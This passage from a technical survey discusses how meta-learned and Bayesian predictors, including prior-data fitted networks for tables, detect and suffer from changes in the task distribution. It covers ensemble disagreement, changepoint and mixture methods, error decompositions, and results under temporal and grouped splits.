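The top-level policy is meant to learn that disagreement within the ensemble predicts bad rewards, but it could learn that *blue* predicts bad rewards. It would then do equally well in training but have no basis for avoiding yellow. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that this can happen if the policy sees the situation directly, because it can then bypass the ensemble. The ensemble's individual values can also reveal the situation indirectly, and giving the policy only their mean and spread reveals less. In the room experiment, the policy received all the individual values and its caution still carried over to grey marbles, but Grau-Moya and colleagues leave a more reliable solution to future work.

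In the room experiment, the policy treated both disagreement and an average value unlike those in training as signs of ambiguity. Its caution therefore doesn't show that disagreement alone would have been enough to cause it.

The ensemble is another weak point, because its members may agree even on an unfamiliar task. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a task is familiar than their disagreement is that it is new. Twenty copies of the learner trained only on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins would all give the same wrong forecast for a fair coin. Real networks disagree because their behaviour on unfamiliar data depends partly on chance during training. But if the training data favour the same shortcut in every run, as in the earlier example with 85% and 95% accuracy, the networks can all make the same error.

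### Whether a broader prior is enough

A Bayesian can reply that all these detectors compensate for a prior that was too narrow. The learner misjudged the observations of 10 because its prior gave them almost no probability, so the developer should have chosen a prior that allowed for them.

Broadening the prior works very well in the Gaussian example. Suppose the new prior gives 99% of its weight to N(0, 1) and 1% to N(0, 100), a much wider distribution. After a single observation of 10, the odds are about 60 million to 1 that the task came from the wide part. After four such observations, the posterior mean is 9.98, compared with 8 under the old prior. The posterior probability of the wide part also serves as a detector, because observations that are surprising under the old prior raise it. By the bound on the extra loss from not knowing the task, the change adds at most 0.015 bits in total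 on a task from N(0, 1). How the developer broadens the prior matters, though, since replacing N(0, 1) with N(0, 100) altogether would add about 2.1 bits on average for the first observation alone.

Coins give a similar result. A learner can put 99% of its prior on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and 1% on an unfamiliar coin that is equally likely to have any bias. If a fair coin gives 10 heads in 20 flips, the learner's probability that the coin is unfamiliar rises from 1% to 19%. After 20 heads in 40 flips, it is 94%.

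Now suppose a device alternates between heads and tails forever. Every hypothesis in the broader prior is a coin with a fixed bias, so the order of the flips doesn't affect the learner's forecasts. After a hundred flips, the learner is confident that the coin is roughly fair, and it forecasts 50% each time although the next flip is perfectly predictable. Surprise doesn't reveal the problem, because the learner gives the alternating sequence the same probability as any other sequence of a hundred flips with 50 heads. The developer can add alternation to the prior, but another pattern could still be missing. A prior over all computer programs, which is the ideal targeted in *Learning Universal Predictors*, would cover every computable pattern, but no algorithm can calculate its exact forecasts.

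Grau-Moya and colleagues describe this as the difference between a closed world, in which the list of hypotheses is complete, and an open one. Broadening the prior is often the easiest remedy when the developer can roughly anticipate how tasks might differ, but it doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. For a trained network, the developer also has to generate suitable training tasks, and the network has to learn them.

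A broader prior doesn't settle Ellsberg's argument, which concerns choices as well as forecasts. If the prior treats gains and losses symmetrically, an agent that maximises expected reward is still indifferent between an unknown marble and a sure payoff of 0. A pessimistic prior makes the agent cautious, which is enough to explain the main result of the marble experiments. An agent that expects every new colour to pay what blue paid would also avoid yellow after bad experiences and choose it after good ones. Ruling out a single prior would require Ellsberg's swap of the winning colour, which the experiments did not include. They show that an agent can learn to use disagreement as a warning, but not that it needs several priors to do so.

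*probly* compared methods that put a probability distribution over possible forecasts, as Bayesian ones do, with *credal* methods, which use a set of distributions. Both kinds were among the top methods in its tests on unfamiliar photographs, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

Some critics regard ambiguity aversion as irrational, since a consistent agent should be able to settle on one prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues answer that acting confidently on an invented prior isn't obviously sensible. Their top-level policy can also learn to take a default action, such as stopping, when the ensemble disagrees, which doesn't require it to estimate the probabilities.

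## Detecting a change in the task distribution from a series of tasks

A high energy score or surprise can flag one task as unusual, but it can't establish that the task distribution has changed. Suppose task means come from N(0, 1) and the next one is 3. A mean at least that high occurs about once in 740 tasks, so a system that meets thousands of tasks will see several even if the distribution never changes. Even a task with zero probability under the prior doesn't prove a change. If a fair coin appears among the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the learner's prior was wrong, but the mint may always have made an occasional fair coin.

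As with the batch of twenty coins, a series can reveal a change even if every task in it is ordinary. A task with a mean of 1 is common under N(0, 1), but the means of six tasks average 1 or more only about 0.7% of the time.

### How evidence accumulates

Suppose the task distribution has moved from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1), and the learner observes each task's mean φ exactly. The evidence from one task is the logarithm of how much more probable it is under the new distribution:

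log [p_new(φ) / p_old(φ)] = ½φ² − ½(φ − 1)² = φ − ½

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. After the change φ averages 1, so each task adds 0.5 nats on average. If the tasks are independent, six of them add about 3 nats, which multiplies the odds of a change by e³, or about 20. A learner that started at even odds now puts the odds of a change at about 20 to 1.

Individual series vary a lot around this average. After six tasks from the new distribution, there is still an 11% chance that the total favours the old one. Starting from even odds is also optimistic. A learner that starts at 99 to 1 against a change needs another 4.6 nats of evidence, or about nine more tasks. The learner also usually doesn't know the new distribution's mean. If its prior for that mean is N(0, 1), six tasks averaging exactly 1 move even odds to only 5 to 1 in favour of a change.

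Noisy estimates slow detection further. With n observations per task and a noise variance of 1, a task's average observation has variance 1 + 1/n around the centre of the task distribution, and the evidence per task falls to n/(2(n + 1)) nats. One observation per task gives 0.25 nats, so reaching 3 nats takes twelve tasks. Four observations give 0.4 nats, which reduces this to about eight tasks. If the noise variance is 9, a single observation gives 0.05 nats, and reaching 3 nats takes sixty tasks.

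A single task provides at most 0.5 nats of evidence on average, however many times it is observed, so it is better to spread observations across tasks. Twenty-four observations give 6 nats if each comes from a different task, but only 2.4 nats if four come from each of six tasks. The learner should also avoid treating its posterior mean for each task as the true value. With four observations, the old prior pulls that mean a fifth of the way back to zero, which reduces the apparent evidence per task from 0.4 to 0.3 nats.

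### Updating beliefs about the prior

The hierarchical model can already use this evidence, because θ describes the task distribution and every task updates the posterior over θ. But the usual model assumes that θ is fixed. If 100 earlier tasks averaged 0 and six new ones average 1, the estimate of θ moves only to 0.06. Moving it halfway to 1 would take about 100 new tasks.

Some methods rely on this equal treatment of old and new data. *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (2024) combines meta-learned networks with simple statistical models that learn by sequential Bayesian updates. The statistical models are immune to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of networks to lose old skills as they train on new data. This helps if the old tasks still matter, but it makes a model with a fixed θ slow to adapt to a change.

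Alternatively, the learner can allow for changes in θ between tasks by adding a small variance q to its posterior over θ before each task. *Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks for Non-Stationary Data* proposes a similar Gaussian diffusion, along with "Bayesian forgetting", and reports better predictions on changing data. In the example with exactly observed tasks, q = 0.01 eventually makes each new task move the estimate 9.5% of the way towards that task's mean. Six tasks with mean 1 then move the estimate from 0 to 0.45 instead of 0.06. However, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.22 even if the distribution stays the same.

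A learner of this kind adapts to changes without reporting them. A developer who wants an alarm, for instance to stop the system or start retraining, also needs a way to decide when a change has happened. The quality of that decision depends on the *detection delay*, the number of tasks between the change and the alarm, and on the rate of false alarms. Accuracy on later tasks does not measure detection, because a system can adapt well without detecting a change.

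### Changepoint detectors that run over tasks

The changepoint recursion works on tasks as well as on single observations, with the run length counting the tasks since the distribution last changed. But a task may be a set of labelled photographs instead of a number, so the detector needs a summary of each task.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Learning on a Sequence of Imbalanced Domains with Difficulty Awareness*, meta-trained networks on six image collections in turn, including sketches, birds and aircraft, without marking where one ended and the next began. They first tried an alarm based on a change in the loss and found it inadequate, because tasks within one collection differ widely and some boundaries are much sharper than others. Their detector has four steps:

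1. Average the network's features over a task's training images.
2. Keep a running average of these features across tasks, and describe each new task by its distances from the last five running averages.
3. Compare the latest 100 descriptions v with the 100 before them, u.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds its own running mean by 1.64 standard deviations.

The third step uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a general measure of the difference between two distributions. Its estimate is the average, over all pairs i ≠ j, of

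k(uᵢ, uⱼ) + k(vᵢ, vⱼ) − k(uᵢ, vⱼ) − k(uⱼ, vᵢ)

where k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) measures similarity. If descriptions resemble others from their own window more than those from the other window, the result is large.

Each description covers two tasks, so a window spans 200 tasks, and detecting a subtle change could take a large share of them. The threshold is also low enough that, if the statistic is roughly Gaussian, as Wang and colleagues assume, it exceeds the threshold on about 5% of steps when nothing has changed. That would be about 2,000 of the 41,000 training steps, whereas the task distribution changes only five times. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so these crossings would come in runs and produce far fewer than 2,000 separate alarms.

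Wang and colleagues report only classification accuracy, so their experiment does not measure how well their system detects changes. With five examples per class, the system reached 60.4%, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative and 68.6% for training on all collections together. It used the detected boundaries to keep a balanced memory of old tasks and to choose which to rehearse, so the gain also reflects the memory and rehearsal. In another test, the sketches came back later in the sequence. Accuracy was again 60.4%, even though the method cannot give a returning collection its old label, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the labels were right.

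Wang, Shen and colleagues describe a later system from the same group in *Learning to Learn and Remember Super Long Multi-Domain Task Sequence*. It applies Adams and MacKay's recursion to similar distances and adds a small new subnetwork when the most probable run length is zero. On a test sequence of 100,000 tasks, 10,000 from each of ten collections, its accuracy was 54.7%. The best alternative that also wasn't given the boundaries scored 49.6%, and a version of the system that was given them scored 55.3%.

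The small gap of 0.6 points suggests that late or missed detections did little harm here. But the version with known boundaries also had a rule for freezing the shared layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detection errors. The main results cover accuracy and forgetting. The main text states that the method detects changes accurately but leaves the analysis to an appendix.

### Mixtures that open a new component

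After a change, a mixture model adds a component for the new distribution and keeps the old one, which a changepoint detector would discard, so it can reuse the old component if familiar tasks return. *Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks* (Jerfel, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) builds such a mixture from MAML, giving each component its own starting point for gradient descent. For every task, the program adapts from each existing starting point and from a fresh one, then compares how well the results fit the task.

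The number of components is not fixed in advance. Before the program sees a task's data, the probability that the task belongs to an existing component ℓ is n_ℓ/(n + ζ), where n_ℓ is the number of earlier tasks in that component and n is the total number of earlier tasks. The probability that it belongs to a new component is ζ/(n + ζ). This rule is called the *Chinese restaurant process*, after an analogy with diners who tend to join crowded tables. The program multiplies each probability by a measure of how well that component's adapted model fits the task's data, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

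Suppose one component, N(0, 1), holds 100 earlier tasks, ζ is 1, and the forecast for the first task of a new component is N(0, 100). The probability that a task belongs to a new component is then 99.6% for a task at 5 and 0.2% for a task at 1. A program that evaluates tasks one by one will almost never detect a shift from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1), even though a few dozen tasks together would make it obvious. It would also treat a single outlier at 5 as a new kind of task.

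Jerfel and colleagues guard against outliers by adding a component only if it would take nearly an equal share of a whole batch of tasks. With ten tasks and one existing component, the new component's probabilities across the batch would have to total 4.75. Their method does not reassign earlier tasks, so modest shifts remain hard to detect.

The method also has to depart from the standard rule in other ways. The counts n_ℓ cover only the last five training steps, and a tuned coefficient sets their weight. Without these changes, the method could not open any new components after the first few steps. After it opens one, a waiting period must pass before it can open another. The balance between delay and false alarms therefore depends on the developer's settings as well as on Bayes' rule.

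Their regression experiment gives some direct evidence of how long detection takes. The network trained on polynomials for 4,000 steps, sine curves for 3,000 and then sawtooth waves, with ten tasks per step and five points per task. New components appeared at step 4,000 and "a bit after 7000", and each remained specialised in its own family of curves. Detection was quick relative to the whole run, but even a twenty-step delay would be 200 tasks. Both changes were also abrupt and between very different families. Jerfel and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and the waiting period suppresses false alarms.

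A second experiment applied a blur, a night effect and a pencil effect to photographs in turn, with 7,500 training steps on each of the first two. At the end of training, the growing mixture was more accurate on the first two effects than mixtures with a fixed number of components. The fixed mixtures did better on whichever effect was current. These accuracy results don't show how quickly the method detected each effect.

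Related methods apply mixtures of models to streams in which the task itself changes. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) infers which of several meta-trained models applies at each step. *Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes* gives each type of dynamics its own Gaussian process, without pretraining.

### Continual Bayesian meta-learning

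Each component in Jerfel and colleagues' mixture is a single starting point, so it doesn't represent uncertainty about θ. Zhang, Fang and colleagues, in *Variational Continual Bayesian Meta-Learning*, give each component a Gaussian distribution over θ and update it recursively:

p(θ | D₁, …, D_t) ∝ p(D_t | θ) × p(θ | D₁, …, D_{t−1})

where p(D_t | θ) averages over the current task's parameters φ. The posterior after one task becomes the prior for the next, so the program need not store old data. To assign a task, it favours components that have already taken many tasks and that need to change little to accommodate this one. The exact posterior is out of reach for a neural network, so the method uses variational inference. It also caps the number of components, at six in the main test.

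Zhang and colleagues trained their method on four image collections in turn: handwritten characters, two sets of everyday photographs, and flowers. Its average accuracy over all four after training was 79.4%, compared with 70.1% for Jerfel and colleagues' method and 76.6% for a Bayesian method with a single distribution over θ. Limiting Zhang and colleagues' method to one component lowered its accuracy to 73.1%, but two components were enough to reach 78.2%.

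The best version departs from Bayes' rule by reducing the penalty for moving θ away from its previous posterior, so new tasks count for more. With the full penalty, accuracy fell to 66.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the posterior collapsing onto the prior, so that the model learns almost nothing from new data.

They also checked which components the trained model assigned to 100 test tasks from each collection. Each of the four collections had its own component, and the two spare components were almost unused. Jerfel and colleagues' method also ended with four groups. This is some evidence against lasting false alarms, but it doesn't show when each component opened. Zhang and colleagues report no detection delay.

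Another weakness of recursive updates is that any error in one approximate posterior carries over into the next prior. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (2025) compares ways of limiting such errors in continual learning without meta-learning. Gaussian mixtures did better than single Gaussians, and methods that rely on the previous posterior as the prior did worse than "likelihood-focused" ones, which also represent what the old data implied. The comparison uses final average accuracy, so it does not measure detection either.

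### Slow drift and rare tasks

All these experiments use abrupt changes, but real conditions often drift. The first tasks from a drifting distribution are hard to distinguish from rare tasks from the old one. Suppose the centre of the task distribution rises by 0.01 per task. After ten tasks, a task at 2.5 is only 1.3 times as likely under the drifted distribution as under the old one. Even a learner that knows the rate of drift needs about 56 tasks to gather 3 nats of evidence for the change, compared with six after the sudden jump, and by then the centre has moved by 0.56.

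A detector that compares recent tasks with slightly older ones may miss slow drift. If the centre rises by 0.001 per task, two adjacent windows of 100 tasks differ by 0.1 on average, which is less than the standard error of 0.14. After 1,000 tasks the centre has moved by a whole unit, but no pair of adjacent windows differs enough to show it clearly. Comparing the latest window with the first would reveal the change, because their averages would differ by more than six standard errors. Slow drift is even harder for Wang and colleagues' detector to catch, because it measures distances from a running average, which follows the drift.

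A learner can mistake a cluster of rare but familiar tasks for a change in the task distribution. Suppose 5% of a medical system's tasks come from a children's ward. If tasks arrive independently, the probability that three in a row come from that ward is 1 in 8,000, and the learner should suspect a change. If the ward sends its tasks in batches of ten, three in a row are no evidence of a change. Adding up the evidence from separate tasks is valid only if the tasks are independent or the learner's model includes how they cluster.

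Drift and rare tasks therefore look alike in a short series. In a longer series, the learner can tell them apart by the order of the tasks, because drift keeps moving in one direction while rare tasks come and go. Until then the learner has to act on a guess, and the effect of a wrong guess depends on the method. If the diffusion learner mistakes a rare task at 4 for drift, its estimate moves by 0.38, and each ordinary task afterwards removes about a tenth of the error. If a mixture model adds a component by mistake, the component stays until a rule removes it, and Jerfel and colleagues used no such rule in their reported experiments.

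## What a mismatched task distribution costs a predictor

If nothing detects a change in the task distribution, a predictor keeps using the prior from its meta-training. This may barely affect its forecasts, or it may ruin them. The harm depends on which tasks have become more common, how well the network had learned them, and whether its prior included them at all. Two theoretical papers from 2026 give bounds on parts of this harm. Most of the measurements come from prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which learn from artificial tables and then make predictions for real ones.

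### Five parts of the error

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) compares a PFN with an oracle that knows the outcome probabilities in every task but not the outcomes themselves. The *excess error* is the PFN's average log loss minus the oracle's.

Some tasks met after deployment are ones that the prior can produce, though perhaps in other proportions. Let λ be their share. The rest have zero probability under the prior. The excess error is then

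coverage + λ × (context + amortisation + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

Suppose an exact Bayesian learner has a prior that matches a mint where 90% of coins are tails-heavy, landing heads 20% of the time, and 10% are heads-heavy, landing heads 80% of the time. Before the first flip of a new coin, it gives heads a 26% chance. If the mix changes to 40% tails-heavy, 40% heads-heavy and 20% fair coins, λ is 0.8 and the learner's excess error on the first flip rises from 0.105 bits to 0.411. The table shows each term's contribution after weighting by λ or 1 − λ.

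| Term | Meaning | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Loss of an exact Bayesian learner on tasks from its own prior, due to limited data | 0.084 |
| Amortisation | Further loss on those tasks because a network only approximates the exact learner | 0 |
| Transport | Change in loss because the familiar tasks now occur in other proportions | 0.290 |
| Coverage | KL divergence from each unfamiliar task to the closest task the prior can produce | 0.064 |
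| Off-support | Loss on unfamiliar tasks, compared with forecasting from that closest task | −0.027 |

The context term is the epistemic uncertainty from the earlier formula, averaged over the training prior. The amortisation term is the average KL divergence from the exact Bayesian forecast to the network's forecast. It is zero here because the learner is exact.

Transport is the largest term because a forecast of 26% is worst for heads-heavy coins, which now make up half of the familiar coins instead of a tenth. In general, transport is the covariance, over tasks drawn from the training prior, between how much more common a task has become and the predictor's excess error on it. It is negative if the change favours tasks the predictor handles well, and zero if the predictor does equally well on all of them.

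The off-support term is negative because 26% is closer to a fair coin's 50% than either known coin is. This advantage disappears after many flips of the fair coin, because the learner usually ends up assigning nearly all its probability to one of the two known kinds. It then loses about 0.32 bits per flip indefinitely. On the known coins, more flips eventually remove both the context and the transport error.

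Of the 0.411 bits lost on the first flip, 0.189 are due to the wrong prior. A learner whose prior matched the new proportions would forecast 50% and still lose the other 0.222 bits relative to the oracle.

Pretraining is meant to reduce only the amortisation error. Reducing the other terms requires more context or a different prior. Three of the terms (coverage, transport and off-support) depend on how well the prior fits, and Hülskamp and colleagues describe measuring them as an open problem. The formula is therefore more useful for reasoning about failures than for diagnosing them.

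### A small average error and a rare family of tasks

A network with a small average error can still have a large error on tasks that were rare in training. Suppose its amortisation error, averaged over the training tasks, is 0.01 nats, and one family made up 1% of those tasks. The error is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so this family can contribute at most 0.01 nats to the average. Its contribution is 1% of its own error, so that error could be as high as 1 nat. At 1 nat, the exact Bayesian forecast typically gives the actual outcome about 2.7 times the probability that the network does.

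If that family grows to half of all tasks after deployment, the average error could rise from 0.01 to 0.5 nats with no change in the network. More generally, if no task becomes more than C times as common, the average of any non-negative error grows by at most a factor of C, which is 50 here. If a task seen after deployment had zero probability in training, no finite C exists, so the bound gives no guarantee.

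Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove a related theorem for sequences. Let η be the amortisation error in bits, added up over a whole sequence. They compare the network with the best possible predictor for the new task distribution. Averaged over the new tasks, the network's total KL error is higher by at most

1.58 × (log₂ C + Cη)

where 1.58 is e/(e − 1). The term log₂ C allows for a cost that even an exact Bayesian learner can incur, because it has to find out from the data which tasks it now faces. The term Cη comes from imperfect training. If every test task belongs to the family that made up 1% of training, C is 100 and log₂ C is 6.6 bits. With η at 0.01 nats, or 0.0144 bits, Cη is 1.44 bits, which is the 1 nat from before. Imperfect training becomes the larger term once η exceeds 0.066 bits.

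The bound on the family's average error depends on the family's total share of training, even if each task in it is very rare. For a single task with training probability w, C is 1/w, so the two terms become log₂(1/w) and η/w.

Li and Teng also show that errors of this size can occur. For example, a task's sequences might always open in a way that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the training mixture. A predictor could match the Bayesian forecast everywhere except after this opening, where it gives every bit a 50% chance for the next 100 steps. Each of these steps adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs in only 1 in 1,000 training sequences on average, so η is at most 0.1. But on this task, the predictor makes those 100 uninformed predictions in every sequence.

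Predictors do much better when the task distribution does not change. Li and Teng measure error as the squared difference between forecast and true probabilities, summed over a sequence. Averaged over the training tasks, imperfect training raises this error by at most 0.69η. They suggest that the contrast between the two cases helps explain why learned predictors, including language models, can score well on broad benchmarks and still do badly in rare situations. The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments, so this explanation remains a conjecture about real models.

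The theorem also supports oversampling tasks that matter. If a developer reserves 10% of training for the rare family instead of 1%, the bound on error from imperfect training falls from 1 nat to 0.1. For the original distribution, C rises only from 1 to 1.11. The tenfold reduction assumes that the network reaches the same η on the new mixture, which may be harder to learn.

When training data is finite, η can be infinite, because a network may assign zero probability to an event missing from that data. In this case, Li and Teng bound the squared error instead.

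### Heavy-tailed training distributions

A developer who doesn't know which rare tasks will matter could give all of them more weight. A *heavy-tailed* distribution does this, because its probability falls off slowly far from the centre. For example, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom can be scaled to have the same mean and variance as N(0, 1). It then produces a task above 5 or below −5 about once in 309 draws, compared with about once in 1.7 million for N(0, 1).

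If deployment consists entirely of such extreme tasks, log₂ C is 8.3 bits for the heavy-tailed prior and 20.7 bits for the Gaussian one, so for the same η, the term Cη is more than 5,000 times smaller with the heavy-tailed prior.

Heavy-tailed task distributions have a drawback when there are few training tasks. A heavy-tailed sample of 10,000 tasks contains about 32 beyond 5, but a sample of 100 has only a 28% chance of containing one or more. If it contains one, that task can dominate the average loss and skew the network towards that one unusual case. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) presents a theory in which heavier tails make it easier to identify the right task from the context, especially after a shift, but worsen generalisation when training data are limited.

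Their generalisation result concerns the gap between the expected loss on new tasks from the training distribution and the training loss. With N training tasks and T observations of each, the gap is at most a constant times

(log 1/δ)^(3/2) × L√(T/N) × (1 + A√T + BT)

with probability at least 1 − δ. L measures how strongly the model's predictions react to a change in one observation, A how strongly the data depend on the task, and B how strongly later observations depend on earlier ones. If the other quantities stay fixed, quadrupling the number of tasks halves the bound. Observations within a task may depend on each other, as words in a text do, but the loss must change smoothly with the forecast and the noise within a task must have light tails.

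This form of the guarantee requires the prior's tail to be light enough that the average of |θ|^q over tasks is finite for some whole number q of at least ln(N/δ), where θ describes the task and N is the number of tasks. With 10,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, q must be at least 13. A Gaussian prior meets this condition because the average is finite for every q. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the average is infinite from q = 3 upwards, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

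Azizian and Hasan report that experiments on stochastic differential equations and processes with memory support their predictions. In one experiment, a value fluctuates randomly but tends to return to a mean. The mean and the speed of return differ between tasks, and the network has to infer both from the path so far. They also cite earlier experiments on character recognition, which suggest that heavier tails improve in-context learning only up to a point.

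The best tail for the training distribution depends partly on how many tasks are available. A PFN developer can generate almost unlimited artificial tasks, so a broad prior has relatively little downside. Someone who meta-trains on 50 real tasks can include far fewer extreme ones.

### Inputs that point to the wrong task

Unlike coin flips, tables have inputs, which can reveal something about the task. In *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) call a prior *separable* if the distribution of the inputs is independent of the rule that links inputs to labels. Standard PFN theory assumes separability, but Kobialka and colleagues prove that this assumption fails even for simple versions of the causal models that generate PFN training tables. It also fails for any mixture of two generators that differ in both their inputs and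 their labelling rules.

With a non-separable prior, the row to be predicted changes the learner's beliefs about the task before anyone supplies its label. Compared with a forecast that uses only the context to infer the task, the probability of label y changes by

Cov(p(y | x), p(x)) / E[p(x)]

where the covariance and the average run over tasks, weighted by their posterior given the context. Label y becomes more likely if the tasks that favour it at x also tend to produce inputs like x. Kobialka and colleagues trained a PFN on a small prior with a known exact answer, and its forecasts included this correction.

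The correction helps if real data have the same link between inputs and labels. Suppose instead that a prior contains only two kinds of hospital. In one, a blood reading averages 0 and 80% of patients have a disease. In the other, the reading averages 3 and 20% have it. Within each hospital, readings have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the disease. A new hospital then uses the model. Its readings average 3, and 80% of its patients have the disease.

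On average, each patient's reading provides 4.5 nats of evidence for the second kind of hospital, while the diagnosis provides 0.83 nats for the first. The odds therefore move towards the wrong kind by a factor of about 39 per patient. After a hundred patients, most of them ill, the learner is practically certain that the disease rate is 20%, even though it has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Data from more patients would make it more confident.

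A separable prior would make the readings irrelevant to the disease rate, and the learner would soon settle on 80%. Kobialka and colleagues prove more generally that when the true task lies outside the prior, a separable prior still leads to the labelling rule in its support that best fits the labels, provided the posterior settles on the closest available task. A non-separable prior may fail to lead to that rule, and the resulting error can be arbitrarily large.

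A PFN can also use the link between inputs and labels, so separability isn't always better. Kobialka and colleagues trained a PFN to use extra unlabelled rows, and it was more accurate than a comparable model without them.

### Comparing trained networks with a reference

Nobody can compute the exact forecast for the priors behind current tabular models, so Hülskamp and colleagues designed a prior for which they could approximate it closely. A random neural network with two small hidden layers produced the labels, and the inputs were either Gaussian or came from a generator of realistic tables. For each test task, they ran 24 long chains of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method for sampling from a posterior, and averaged the forecasts.

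PFNs trained on this prior were only slightly worse than the reference for contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows. With Gaussian inputs and at least 1,024 rows of context, 10% of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the remaining error. The networks were well calibrated on average, so a calibration test would not have revealed this error.

The error also depended on how often a given context size had appeared in training. At 4,096 rows, one network diverged from the reference 5.5 times as much as a single chain did, and a network trained on fewer large tables diverged 11 times as much as the chain.

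In another test, Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3 and generated the labels with the same kind of random network as before. Under this prior, the inputs carry no information about the labelling rule, so the exact Bayesian method needs no change. But the PFN's disadvantage grew with the scaling factor at every context size from 64 rows upwards. At 4,096 rows, it lost more from imperfect approximation than the reference lost from not knowing the task. A network can therefore fail even when its prior contains the right labelling rule, because it was trained on few such inputs.

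### Disagreement between networks

Without a reference, a developer can still train several PFNs separately and compare them. Let q̄ be the average of their forecasts. For the log loss,

average error of the members = error of q̄ + gain from averaging

and the gain is never negative. If two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average loss is 0.399 nats. The averaged forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357, so averaging gains 0.042 nats. The gain is zero only if the networks agree.

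Measuring disagreement between networks requires no labels, but it reveals only the part of the error that differs between them. Averaging their predictions can't correct an error they all share.

Hülskamp and colleagues tested whether more training makes the networks agree, using small versions of TabICLv2, a current open tabular model, and of a simplified TabPFN. As the number of training datasets M grew, the part of the error due to limited training data fell roughly in proportion to 1/M, as expected from theory. Disagreement fell quickly at first but levelled off beyond about 10,000 datasets. Between that point and the largest training sets, the share of predictions on which two TabICLv2 networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Increasing the model from 1.5 to 9 million parameters reduced this share from 7.5% to 5.9% on real tables with contexts of 1,000 rows.

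Because of this remaining disagreement, averaging the forecasts of several networks improved them. Hülskamp and colleagues trained eight full-size TabICLv2 networks, each for 27.5% of the official number of training steps, and averaged their forecasts. On TabArena, the ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification and all 13 regression datasets. On another collection of 170 classification datasets, the ensemble improved log loss by about 0.8%, and this gain stayed about the same as training progressed. Four networks achieved about 85% of the gain from eight.

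The ensemble scored 1552 on TabArena's classification rating, which is based on pairwise wins, compared with 1460 to 1514 for its members and 1575 for the official model. It needed about three times as much computation as the official model to train and eight times as much for each prediction. But its members can train in parallel, which takes about 37% of the official model's training time.

Disagreement was also higher on tables unlike those in the prior. The members' average divergence from their joint forecast had a median of 0.0011 nats on 30 familiar kinds of table and 0.0043 nats on 38 others. The median share of differing labels rose from 1.0% to 2.2%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The comparison mostly measures the effect of unfamiliar table sizes, because 33 of the 38 had more rows, columns or classes than the prior allowed, and only 18 required predictions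 for a later period or an unseen group.

### Later periods and unseen groups

The decomposition assumes that the context and the test rows come from the same task. This is often false in real applications. In a *temporal split*, the test rows are more recent than all the training rows. In a *grouped split*, they come from groups absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital or country. In both cases, the test rows may come from a different task than the context, and the model has no labelled rows from that task.

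Old rows can mislead a model in this situation. *TabDivER* (2026) notes that methods that select the most similar past rows as context may choose rows with outdated labels. Selecting more diverse rows for an older version of TabPFN improved its average AUC on industrial datasets with temporal splits only slightly, from 0.904 to 0.909.

An average can also hide failures within one table. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested TabPFN on data from three US states. Its mean score was 79.6 within a state and 78.2 when the context came from a different state. The worst-served group scored much lower, at 66.8 and 64.2. Moving between states lowered scores by about 2 points, while the gap between the average and the worst group was about 13. One version of the paper's adaptation method raised the worst group's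 score across states to 68.3 and left the mean almost unchanged. But it lowered the worst group's score by 5.4 points when the context came from Massachusetts and the test rows from Michigan.

In tests by Loza and colleagues, models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better after a shift. The largest losses came when models predicted lead levels in children from households at a different poverty level. The tests included no conventional models, so they don't show whether models that adapt through their input cope better or worse than conventional ones.

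Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, made that comparison on 142 datasets, testing untuned tabular foundation models against eight conventional methods, including decision-tree ensembles and neural networks. They tried up to 25 configurations of each conventional method and combined the best ones. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, and some helped develop other models in the comparison.

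Overall, the conventional methods did better on both temporal and grouped splits. But 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and foundation models do badly on very large tables even without a shift. Purucker and colleagues therefore modelled the rank of the best foundation model as a function of several dataset properties at once. Only grouped splits and more than 100,000 rows had a significant effect. Because temporal splits had no significant effect of their own, the results don't support the conclusion in an earlier version of *Beyond IID* that conventional methods dominate whenever the data are not independent and identically distributed.

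This result concerns relative performance, so foundation models may lose accuracy over time and still keep their rank because conventional methods lose as much. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found that conventionally trained deep networks often deteriorate on later data, which they attribute partly to how developers split the data for training and validation.

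PFNs may do poorly on grouped splits, where the test rows come from groups that are not in the context. In the standard artificial tables used for pretraining, the context and test rows come from the same distribution, so the network doesn't learn to ignore patterns that hold only within the groups it has seen. Conventional methods can partly compensate through tuning. Purucker and colleagues held out whole groups when choosing between configurations, which favours those that work on new groups.

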